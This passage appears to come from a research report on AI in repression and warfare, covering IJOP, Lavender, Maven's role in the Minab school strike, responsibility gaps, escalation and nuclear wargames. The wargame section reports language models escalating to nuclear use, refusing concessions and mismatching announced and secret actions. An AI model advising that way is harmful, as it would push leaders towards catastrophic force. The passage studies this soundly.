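Police can also start with a smaller group. Suppose 50 of 1,000 former protesters plan to protest again. The original system would flag nearly all 50 and about 10 of the others, so 84% of its flags would be right. The holiday arrests in Moscow resemble this approach, with past protest as the predictor. However, police using it miss anyone who is new to politics.

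Anastasopoulos and Lian also raise problems that better software doesn't solve so easily. People who know what a system looks for use coded language or leave their phones at home, so a model trained on last year's dissidents may miss this year's. Local officials hide trouble from their superiors, or exaggerate it when the superiors demand vigilance. Frightened citizens conceal their opinions, so nobody has a reliable list of real opponents with which to train a system or measure its accuracy. This also threatens the three-check calculation, because three models trained on the same arrest records would tend to reproduce the prejudices of the officers who made the arrests.

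Activists who avoid phones and public posts are harder to catch, but they also find it harder to recruit strangers. A government may be content with hindering recruitment, even if its predictions are poor.

### Whether mistakes cause a backlash

The calibration dilemma also assumes that false positives hurt the government. Anastasopoulos and Lian's main evidence is China's pandemic "Health Code", which assigned people a green, yellow or red status that could determine whether they could travel or leave home. Some people received red codes by mistake and went into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. In 2022, during a crisis at rural banks in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to protest. That November, people in several cities protested against lockdowns with blank sheets of paper. The government eased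 the rules on 7 December, but the authorities also detained or pressured some protesters.

These events support the argument only loosely. The health codes estimated infection risk, not dissent. In Henan the software apparently made no mistake, since officials already knew who the depositors were and turned a public health tool against them. More accurate software would not have prevented this function creep. The November protests were largely about lockdowns, which people would have resented even if every code had been correct. But the protests do show that a system for finding individuals can struggle to contain widely shared anger.

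False positives may also cause little anger if few people hear about them. *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu, Kostka and Cao 2022) attributes much of the public's support for these systems to ignorance of their repressive side. Digital repression targets individuals and is hard to see, and censorship hides it further. But people can't be frightened by repression they never hear about, so a government that hides it to avoid a backlash gives up some deterrence.

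Police can also limit the anger by not treating all 10,098 people on the list alike. They might watch most of them secretly, stop a few hundred from travelling to the capital, and arrest only those they have other evidence against. An innocent person who is watched secretly loses a good deal of privacy but may never know there is anything to protest.

### Xinjiang

The Chinese authorities detained people in Xinjiang on a mass scale despite having crude methods for choosing them. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which collects biometric, medical, location and communications data on the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, describes the platform as using predictive analytics to flag "risky" people. But the later paper by Sania and colleagues, including Barez, cites investigations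 which found that simple rules, rather than machine learning, determine whom police detain. Computer vision does help to gather the data. Officials can also enter information such as whether a resident has donated to a mosque or preached without authorisation.

Police can't use such rules to distinguish a person who is planning violence from a devout shopkeeper, but that matters less to a government willing to detain both. In the example of the million people, police who lock up everyone on the list would imprison 99% of the real opponents and 9,999 innocent people. The calibration dilemma restrains a government only if those people, their relatives or sympathetic strangers can punish it. A minority under heavy police control, in a country with no free press, has little chance of doing so. And if the aim is to subdue the whole group, officials may not regard any of its members as a false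 positive.

IJOP is therefore a strong precedent for mass repression using software that predicts poorly. The software's contribution is harder to judge, because the authorities also had checkpoints, detention camps and officials who reported on residents' religious lives.

### Six systems in democracies and autocracies

Sania and colleagues' comparison, published in June 2026, covers IJOP and Sfera as well as Flock's number-plate cameras in the United States, British police vans with live facial recognition, Israel's target-selection system Lavender, and SlimmeCheck, a model that Amsterdam developed to detect welfare fraud. The researchers examined each system at ten stages, including its original purpose, procurement, testing and oversight. They looked for features that made authoritarian practices easier, such as arresting people pre-emptively or escaping oversight. They drew on public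 records, technical audits, journalism and reports by human rights groups.

They had expected large differences between democracies and autocracies but found similar features in both. Agencies combined data from many sources and used civil records or services for policing. Some systems used ethnicity or nationality, or treated people differently because of them. Laws left gaps, and staff ignored safeguards. For example, Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts law enforcement from its restrictions, while Britain has relied on a patchwork of recommendations that leaves the officers in its facial recognition vans wide discretion.

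Six selected cases can show that a feature occurs under different kinds of government, but not how common it is or whether it causes repression. The researchers chose systems partly because enough public information about them existed in English. They also looked only for features that enable authoritarian practices, and left features that restrain those practices, such as effective courts, for later work. This design probably makes democracies and autocracies look more alike than they are. The comparison also doesn't measure whether any of the systems reduced dissent.

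Amsterdam abandoned SlimmeCheck after tests showed that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who weren't Dutch citizens, and that it performed worse than the city's existing method. The city could use those results to justify the decision. Nobody has published the results of IJOP's pilot, and the system is still expanding.

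## Machine-selected targets and responsibility for deaths

Armed forces, like the police in Xinjiang, use software to pick people and places out of large databases. An air strike cannot be reversed, whereas a benefits office can repay a family it has wronged. The failure starts when commanders want more targets than their staff can properly examine. Staff quickly approve the targets the software supplies, and a strike kills people whom nobody had a right to attack. The officer then blames the software, the supplier blames the data, and the commander says an officer approved the target.

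### Weapons that choose and software that proposes

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks a target without human intervention (*A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*). One example would be a drone that circles over a battlefield and dives at anything it classifies as a tank. A decision-support system only makes proposals. Maven, for instance, can suggest a target and a weapon, but an officer has to approve the strike.

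Armies already use AI decision support on a large scale, so it raises the question of accountability sooner than autonomous weapons, which attract most of the public alarm. Activists cited in the Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts but are not yet in wide use. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

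The officer's signature also makes the problem easier to overlook, much as Green says of human oversight in general. The signature seems to settle who is responsible, whereas everybody can see that the question needs an answer when a drone picks its own victim.

### Where a person can refuse

A strike on a fixed site goes through roughly these steps:

1. An analyst records what the site is. She can mark the record as doubtful or out of date.
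2. Software combines the record with images and intercepted signals and proposes a target. Nobody refuses anything here, though someone has decided how much evidence the software needs.
3. A targeting officer checks the proposal. He can reject it or ask for new images.
4. Lawyers and specialists in civilian harm assess the strike. They can object.
5. A commander approves it, or doesn't.
6. A crew fires. The crew of a ship launching a cruise missile may see only coordinates, so it has little basis for refusing.

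AI now does some of the tasks in the middle of this list. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) says Maven classifies targets, recommends weapons and produces strike packages in near real time. It also reports that Claude, the Anthropic model in Maven, ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* describes a smaller role for Claude, in which it helps intelligence officers identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets.

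If Military Times is right, the lawyer at step 4 may start from a finished argument for the strike. Experiments on automation bias give some reason to worry about this. The lawyer can still refuse, but she has to find any flaw in the argument herself, perhaps without seeing the original images.

### The argument that nobody is to blame

In *The responsibility gap*, published in 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is fairly to blame. His argument goes roughly like this:

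1. It is fair to blame people for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns as it operates can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could foresee or control.
3. It is therefore unfair to blame either of them for some of the harm it does.
4. The machine can't take the blame itself.

Robert Sparrow applied this reasoning to weapons in *Killer Robots* in 2007. He added the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths, and then considered who that could be. Programmers may have warned the army that the weapon would sometimes choose badly, and the more autonomous it is, the less the programmers determine its choices. The commander sent it into battle but didn't pick the target. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such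 weapons would be wrong.

The first premise is too strict. A man who drives with brakes he knows are faulty can't foresee which pedestrian he will hit, but he is to blame for driving. A commander who releases an unpredictable weapon is to blame in the same way. Proposals at the UN talks on autonomous weapons follow similar reasoning. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* lists, as a possible basis for consensus, the principle that the law of war binds states, warring parties and individuals, not machines, and that those bound by it remain responsible at all times. A draft text from July 2026 would forbid the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Under that rule, a commander who said nobody could have predicted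 the weapon's behaviour might well be admitting to a violation.

This reply still leaves a smaller gap in responsibility. Suppose a weapon picks the wrong target once in 1,000 attacks in careful tests, the commander reasonably accepts that risk, and the weapon then kills a family. She wasn't reckless, so it is hard to say what she did wrong. Armies already accept deaths for which nobody is clearly to blame, such as those caused when a bomb's tail fin jams, though Sparrow could answer that a jammed fin doesn't select a target as this weapon does.

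Parliament can hold the defence ministry accountable for the deaths even if no individual deserves punishment. It can ask what the tests showed and who accepted the risk, and it can make the ministry compensate the survivors.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has nearly the opposite worry, that the wrong person will be blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and its makers. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly in conditions they had little practice with because of automation.

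A targeting officer who approves 200 proposals in a shift is in a similar position. Her name is on each approval, but her superiors chose the software, set the pace and decided how many colleagues she had.

### Lavender

The best-known allegations about machine-selected human targets concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, published *'Lavender'*, an article by the journalist Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that a system called Lavender rated nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants, and that at its peak it had marked about 37,000 people as suspects.

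According to the article, the army approved the use of these lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct. If the sample's error rate held for all 37,000 people listed, about 3,700 were there by mistake. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that it was a man. At that rate, one officer could approve the whole list in about 206 hours of work. Checking the target's sex would catch cases where a militant's wife was now using his phone, but it would miss a man mistaken for a militant because he had the same name or a similar pattern of calls.

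These figures don't include how many people the army attacked because of Lavender, and the people it marked were not necessarily killed. The 90% figure also depends on who counts as a militant. One officer said the number of people marked kept changing with the threshold for being a Hamas operative, and that a broader definition included police and civil defence workers.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said the system in question was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers may attack, and that analysts must independently check that each target is lawful.

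A talk from February 2023 is evidence against the first part of that denial. *IDF colonel discusses 'data science magic powder' for locating terrorists*, which The Guardian published a week after Abraham's article, reports that the head of data science and AI at Israel's signals intelligence unit said his team had used machine learning during fighting in Gaza in 2021 to find unknown militants who resembled known ones. He also said that people made the decisions. The talk shows that the military had used this kind of tool, but it does not establish Lavender's error rate or how quickly officers approved names during the later war.

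In December 2024, the New York Times article *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters* reported that an order on 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. That is close to the limit Abraham's sources had described for junior militants, and it supports that part of their account. The military acknowledged changing its rules but said it had obeyed the law.

Sania and colleagues accepted Lavender as an AI system in their six-country comparison, but they relied on public sources, so their study doesn't independently confirm the reports. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of approvals within seconds are probably wrong. The figures of 37,000 people, 10% and 20 seconds still rest on testimony from anonymous officers, which is detailed and partly corroborated but is not an official finding.

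### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

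Nobody disputes that the United States used AI in the campaign. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said his forces were using a "variety of advanced AI tools". How far AI contributed to the attack on the school is much less clear.

The mistake began years earlier. The school stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound. A wall separating the school from the compound went up from 2013 to 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Military Times. Some American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as military.

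Anonymous officials have given two accounts of how the error went uncorrected until the strike. In the first, databases contained warnings that intelligence about potential Iranian targets was badly out of date, but senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, CNN). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike*, also relaying CNN, adds that the warnings were part of the Pentagon's software for developing targets.

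Bloomberg's sources put more weight on misplaced trust in AI. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports their claim that some CENTCOM staff relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

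Both accounts may be true, since one officer can override a warning that another never sees. But they have different implications for blame. A commander who knowingly ignores a warning is reckless in the ordinary sense, and Matthias's argument doesn't excuse him. An officer who wrongly assumes that the software has checked the age of the intelligence is more like Elish's pilot, especially if nobody told her what it doesn't check.

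The Pentagon had also dismissed many of the people whose job was to object. CENTCOM's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, according to i24NEWS's *كيف قُصفت مدرسة في إيران؟*, another report on Bloomberg's investigation. If that person had reviewed 1,000 targets in the week before the war, working ten hours every day, they would have had about four minutes for each.

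Official findings establish less than these reports suggest. A preliminary military inquiry found the United States at fault, but the public learned this from unnamed officials. An officer from outside CENTCOM submitted an investigative report in April, but the Pentagon had not released the findings by late November. People who described the inquiry to Bloomberg said that overreliance on AI contributed to the deaths. Former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame, not AI, because people had given Maven outdated data.

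A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a separate strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd. The finding isn't binding, and it doesn't settle how much AI contributed. That contribution may not matter much legally. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence was itself a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law requires of an attacker whatever software it uses.

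The obstacle to accountability in this case is therefore fairly ordinary. The inquiry has apparently interviewed the people involved, but CENTCOM has withheld its report from members of Congress, who have repeatedly asked for it. As of early July, CENTCOM hadn't requested the detailed damage review that the Defense Intelligence Agency almost always carries out after a notable strike. A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation had replaced that review, while another source said both could have gone ahead. President Trump has said he doesn't think "there can be a conclusive report".

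### The rules in late 2026

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person doesn't have to approve each attack. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

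These approvals don't apply to a targeting platform that leaves the choice to an officer. Maven can therefore propose 1,000 targets in a day without the review that a single autonomous drone design would need. The directive is only departmental policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

The UN talks have a similar gap. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and makes decisions by consensus. In a United Nations transcript, the chair of the expert group explains that a weapon counts as autonomous if people give it a category of targets and it selects which ones to attack. The chair distinguishes this from cases where people have picked out a particular formation themselves. A system that proposes targets for an officer to approve would apparently fall outside the definition.

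For weapons that do meet it, the July draft required human judgement and control, realistic testing, and behaviour that people can predict, trace and explain. The ICRC supported the draft as a basis for negotiations but objected that it did not ban autonomous weapons that target people. It also objected to the removal of an earlier rule limiting attacks to things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. That rule would have ruled out attacking a bus that carries soldiers in the morning but may be full of civilians by the time a weapon finds it.

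The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a United Nations committee. On 21 November the convention's review conference agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord, but did not commit to binding rules. Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

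### Better aim or more strikes

Supporters of military AI argue that it can spare civilians by catching things that tired officers miss. It might catch, for example, that the school in Minab had a website and was active on social media. At 30 minutes per site, an analyst would need 500 hours to search for such signs at 1,000 targets, but software could do much of this quickly. After the attack, Palantir built tools to recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inaccuracies that people may have missed, according to a source cited by Bloomberg.

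Better image recognition alone might not have saved the school. Military Times puts Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60%, but the missiles seem to have hit the place the planners intended, and the planners were wrong about what was there.

Critics answer that making targets easier to identify leads to more strikes. Suppose an air force makes 100 strikes a day, of which 5% hit the wrong place. AI cuts the error rate to 2%, and the air force increases its strikes to 1,000 a day. Each strike is now less likely to hit the wrong place, but mistaken strikes rise from 5 to 20 a day. To keep them at 5, the error rate would have to fall to 0.5%.

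More strikes could still save lives overall if they ended a war sooner. The war with Iran gives little support for this, since Iran was still attacking American forces in the region nearly nine months after the war began. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. But one war can't settle the question, because nobody knows how it would have gone with fewer strikes.

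The quality of targets may also fall as the number grows. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets in Iran. An army that wants to keep up the same number of strikes must then accept weaker evidence or less important targets. Officers who used Lavender described something similar when they spoke of moving the threshold.

Present evidence favours the critics, because the increase in strikes is well documented and the promised improvement in accuracy is mostly unproven. Such an improvement is possible, but Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so don't get them. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine makes the decision. Without that check, an air force can't know its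 error rate, so it can't tell whether its AI is making strikes more discriminating.

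## Military escalation faster than human decision

A mistaken strike can start or widen a war. If the country that was hit believes the strike was deliberate, it may strike back, and its enemy may respond with a larger attack. Wars have escalated this way for centuries without computers. This section covers the narrower case in which automated systems reacting to each other, or leaders relying on automated advice, escalate a conflict to a level that nobody chose.

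AI could cause military escalation in three ways. In machine-speed interaction, each side's systems respond to the other's before anyone can intervene. In a false warning, a system reports an attack that isn't happening, and people act on the report. With biased advice, leaders have time to think, but the software that analyses the crisis for them favours recommending force. Requiring a human to make the final decision helps most against machine-speed interaction. It helps less against false warnings and biased advice, because they mislead the person deciding.

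### The flash crash

No well-documented war has escalated because machines reacted to each other, so writers on the subject often turn to the stock market. On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, combine the regulators' account with trading records for the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. Events went roughly like this:

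1. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. They avoid holding much for long, so they soon sold too, often to one another.
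3. This trading back and forth raised the volume, and the fund's program sold faster as volume rose.
4. Buyers disappeared. By 2:45:28 the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. The E-mini had fallen 5% in four and a half minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.
5. The exchange's computer then automatically stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could enter or cancel orders, but no sales went through.
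6. When trading resumed, the E-mini recovered. Some individual shares went on falling for several minutes, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

The third step caused much of the damage. Suppose 20,000 contracts are traded in one minute, so the program sells 1,800 in the next. If the fast traders then trade contracts among themselves until the volume reaches 60,000 a minute, the program sells 5,400, even though there are no new buyers.

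The crash did not require a malfunction. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before it. The firms that stood ready to buy and resell never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

Rival armed forces could produce the same kind of feedback. Suppose one navy's ships automatically jam any drone that comes within ten kilometres, and the other navy's drones automatically call for support when jammed. Each rule looks sensible to the officer who approved it. But when more drones arrive, the ships jam those too, and within minutes both sides have large forces in one place, though neither admiral sent them there.

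But every E-mini trade went through one exchange, which could stop everyone trading at once and had set the trigger for a halt in advance. Exchanges also cancelled many of the most absurd trades afterwards. No equivalent authority can halt two opposing navies, or undo the sinking of a ship.

War also has checks on escalation that markets lack. Ships and tank brigades take hours to move, and most weapons still need an officer's approval to fire. Switching off automatic responses usually calms a military confrontation, whereas a trader who switches off his computer during a crash makes it worse by leaving the market with one buyer fewer. The commander may, however, leave his own forces exposed.

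Cyber operations are more like the market than naval operations are, because both attack and defence are software. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports a warning from Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. If an AI system interfered with a country's nuclear command network, its government might have minutes to decide whether a rival had ordered an attack. American regulators took until 30 September to publish their main findings on the 6 May crash, even though they had complete trading records and faced no enemy, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

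### Petrov and the Patriots

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow, monitoring data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov's job was to pass such warnings up the chain of command, but he told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radar showed nothing. Investigators concluded that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

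The common claim that Petrov saved the world is a little overstated, because he couldn't launch anything, his superiors might also have doubted the warning, and much of the account comes from him. But his reasoning was good, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000, the system always detects a real attack, and it gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. In a million nights there would be 10 attacks and about 1,000 false alarms, so an alarm has only a 1% chance of being real. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms usually show just a few, the chance that such an alarm is real drops to about 1 in 10,000.

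The same arithmetic gives a less reassuring result in a crisis. If tension raises the chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000 a night, half of all alarms are real, even before considering how many missiles the system reports. Petrov's alarm came during a tense period, less than four weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner. A better warning system also makes its rare false alarms more believable. If it gave a false alarm only once in 100,000 nights, half of its peacetime alarms would be real, and an officer would have far less reason to doubt one.

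The Patriot crews of 2003 had much less information than Petrov. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both men aboard. The software had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radar. The plane did not answer the battery's electronic request for identification, and the battery's crew, who thought the missile was coming for them, had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

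On 2 April another battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system had shown a ballistic missile that didn't exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer had told the crew to make the launchers ready, not to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, and it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

Petrov had several minutes, a second source of evidence and a clear idea of what a real attack would look like, while the crew that fired on the Tornado had a minute and only a screen to go on. These circumstances probably explain their different decisions more than their characters do. This fits the evidence from the Allegheny hotline, where staff who could check the original records caught some of the software's errors.

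Neither Patriot accident escalated the war, because the planes were on the same side as the battery. Mistakenly shooting down a Russian or Chinese plane would have been much more dangerous.

### Language models in simulated crises

Most of the evidence on biased advice comes from games in which language models play governments. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues invented eight countries, all played by the same model in any one game, which lasted 14 simulated days. Each country could choose actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4, and ran ten games per model for each of three starting situations.

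According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases arms races ended in nuclear use. Asia Financial's *US Asks China to Declare AI Will Never Control Its Nuclear Arms* reports that one version of GPT-4 justified a nuclear launch with the words "We have it! Let's use it!" That version had not yet been trained on human feedback, so it was a poor stand-in for a product a ministry might buy. All five models are now obsolete, and the study matters mainly because later researchers built on it.

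In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), more than 100 national-security experts played in teams through a two-move crisis between the United States and China, and models including GPT-4 simulated the same teams. Humans and models agreed on about half of the 21 available actions. The models' aggressiveness changed when they had to write out a discussion between team members before choosing, instead of stating the team's actions directly. These simulated discussions contained little real interaction, and a player's background made no meaningful difference to what the model had that player do. The game offered no nuclear options, so it can't show whether models would use nuclear weapons more readily than experts.

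#### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two players in each game led rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. On each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both players' choices took effect simultaneously. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent accidents.

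At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

GPT-5.2 behaved differently when a scenario had a deadline. In open-ended games it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against another model. In games with a deadline it used them every time and won 75% of its matches. Payne acknowledges that the deadline scenarios also differed in other ways, so time pressure may not explain the whole change.

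All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and the accident rule turned it into all-out war. On one of those turns, GPT-5.2 had written that its strikes were strictly limited to military targets. This is close to the failure mode, although the escalation here came from a random number.

The scoring rule explains some of these results. The player who took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Players saw the results of earlier turns, so they could learn that restraint lost territory. Payne calls the absence of concessions puzzling and suggests that training may have made models unable to capitulate. A simpler explanation is that conceding was usually a bad move in this game. A player could even win a game that included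 an all-out nuclear attack, which no sane leader would regard as a victory.

#### The same questions, asked five times

Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and wording to make 9,514 questions, and put each question to eight models five times. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. They threatened to use them more often. The combined rate of threats and use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. This rate averaged 31% when the models were advising North Korea and 10% when they were advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since real states have different nuclear doctrines.

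GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, so their results can be roughly compared. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, it would use them in about 28% of games (1 − 0.98¹⁶). GPT-5.2 used them in 64%. More turns alone don't explain the gap, and the likelier causes are the rules, the deadlines and an opponent that kept escalating. Neither experiment's figure is a general rate at which GPT-5.2 recommends nuclear war.

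The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to a crisis question agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A minister who asked only once might be advised to threaten a nuclear strike without learning that asking again would have produced a milder recommendation. This is probably the most useful finding for anyone buying such a system, because they can check for inconsistency without knowing the right answer.

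No government is known to let a language model decide on war, and these games can't show what would happen if one did. They also don't measure how a real leader treats a model's advice when generals and diplomats are advising her too. The results also depend on which moves the models are offered. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models picked it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers and proposed conditional cooperation. Neither Jensen and colleagues nor Payne had human players for comparison, so their results can't show that people would have been more careful.

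### The pressure to remove human delay

A common argument holds that governments will hand decisions to machines even if they would prefer not to:

1. In some kinds of fighting, the side that reacts faster has an advantage.
2. Human approval takes time.
3. No government can verify that its rival still requires human approval.
4. Each government thinks that being slower is worse than a higher risk of accidents.
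5. Each therefore removes human approval, although both would be better off if neither did.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers in the table are invented and show how good each outcome is for the government making the choice.

| | Rival keeps human approval | Rival removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep human approval | 3 | 0 |
| Remove it | 4 | 1 |

Removing human approval is better in either column, so both governments do it and get 1 each instead of 3. But this depends on how each government judges the risk of accidents. If two fast systems facing each other are likely to start a war, the bottom-right figure might be −2. A government with a fast rival would then do better to keep human approval and get 0. It might still remove approval first in the hope that its rival would hold back, so some danger remains, but it is no longer inevitable that both governments remove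 approval.

The first two premises are sound for air defence and cyber operations, as the Patriot crew's single minute suggests. The third is also strong, because satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has but not whether a program needs an officer's approval. The fourth is a claim about what leaders believe, and public remarks offer some evidence for it. The Pentagon's AI chief compared a slowdown to unilateral disarmament, and War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes President Trump's comment that "whoever wins AI wins". Both men were talking about AI in general, though, and a leader can want the best AI without wanting it to fire missiles.

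Commanders have good reasons to resist automation. They answer for what their forces do, and a weapon that might shoot down their own pilots is a liability however fast it is. Nuclear forces also change slowly. The US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a nuclear command system until 2019. Speed is also less valuable in nuclear war, since a country with missile submarines at sea can still retaliate days after a first strike.

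This last point is weaker for countries that doubt their missiles would survive an attack. Horowitz, Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argued in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that such countries are the most likely to accept risky automation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts it still needed officers in a bunker to act, so even a government that feared losing its leadership did not fully automate retaliation. Perimeter may also have made the leaders less likely to launch hastily, because they no longer had to launch at the first warning to be sure of retaliating.

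The competition argument is therefore fairly convincing for missile defence and cyber operations, but weak for the decision to launch nuclear weapons. A fast exchange of cyberattacks could still disable part of a nuclear command system and present leaders with a nuclear crisis.

### Promises of human control

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have promised in varying terms that people, not machines, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 an American official said that Washington had made this commitment and asked China and Russia to do the same. On 16 November that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reports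 that the Chinese summary of the meeting also included this point.

Nuclear-armed states have been less willing to accept others' wording. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for exclusive human control of nuclear command systems, and no nuclear-armed state supported it, according to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*. Pravda.Ru is not a reliable source for details.

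In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks points out that neither arrangement has any means of enforcement or verification, and compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, which aimed to prevent misunderstandings without limiting weapons.

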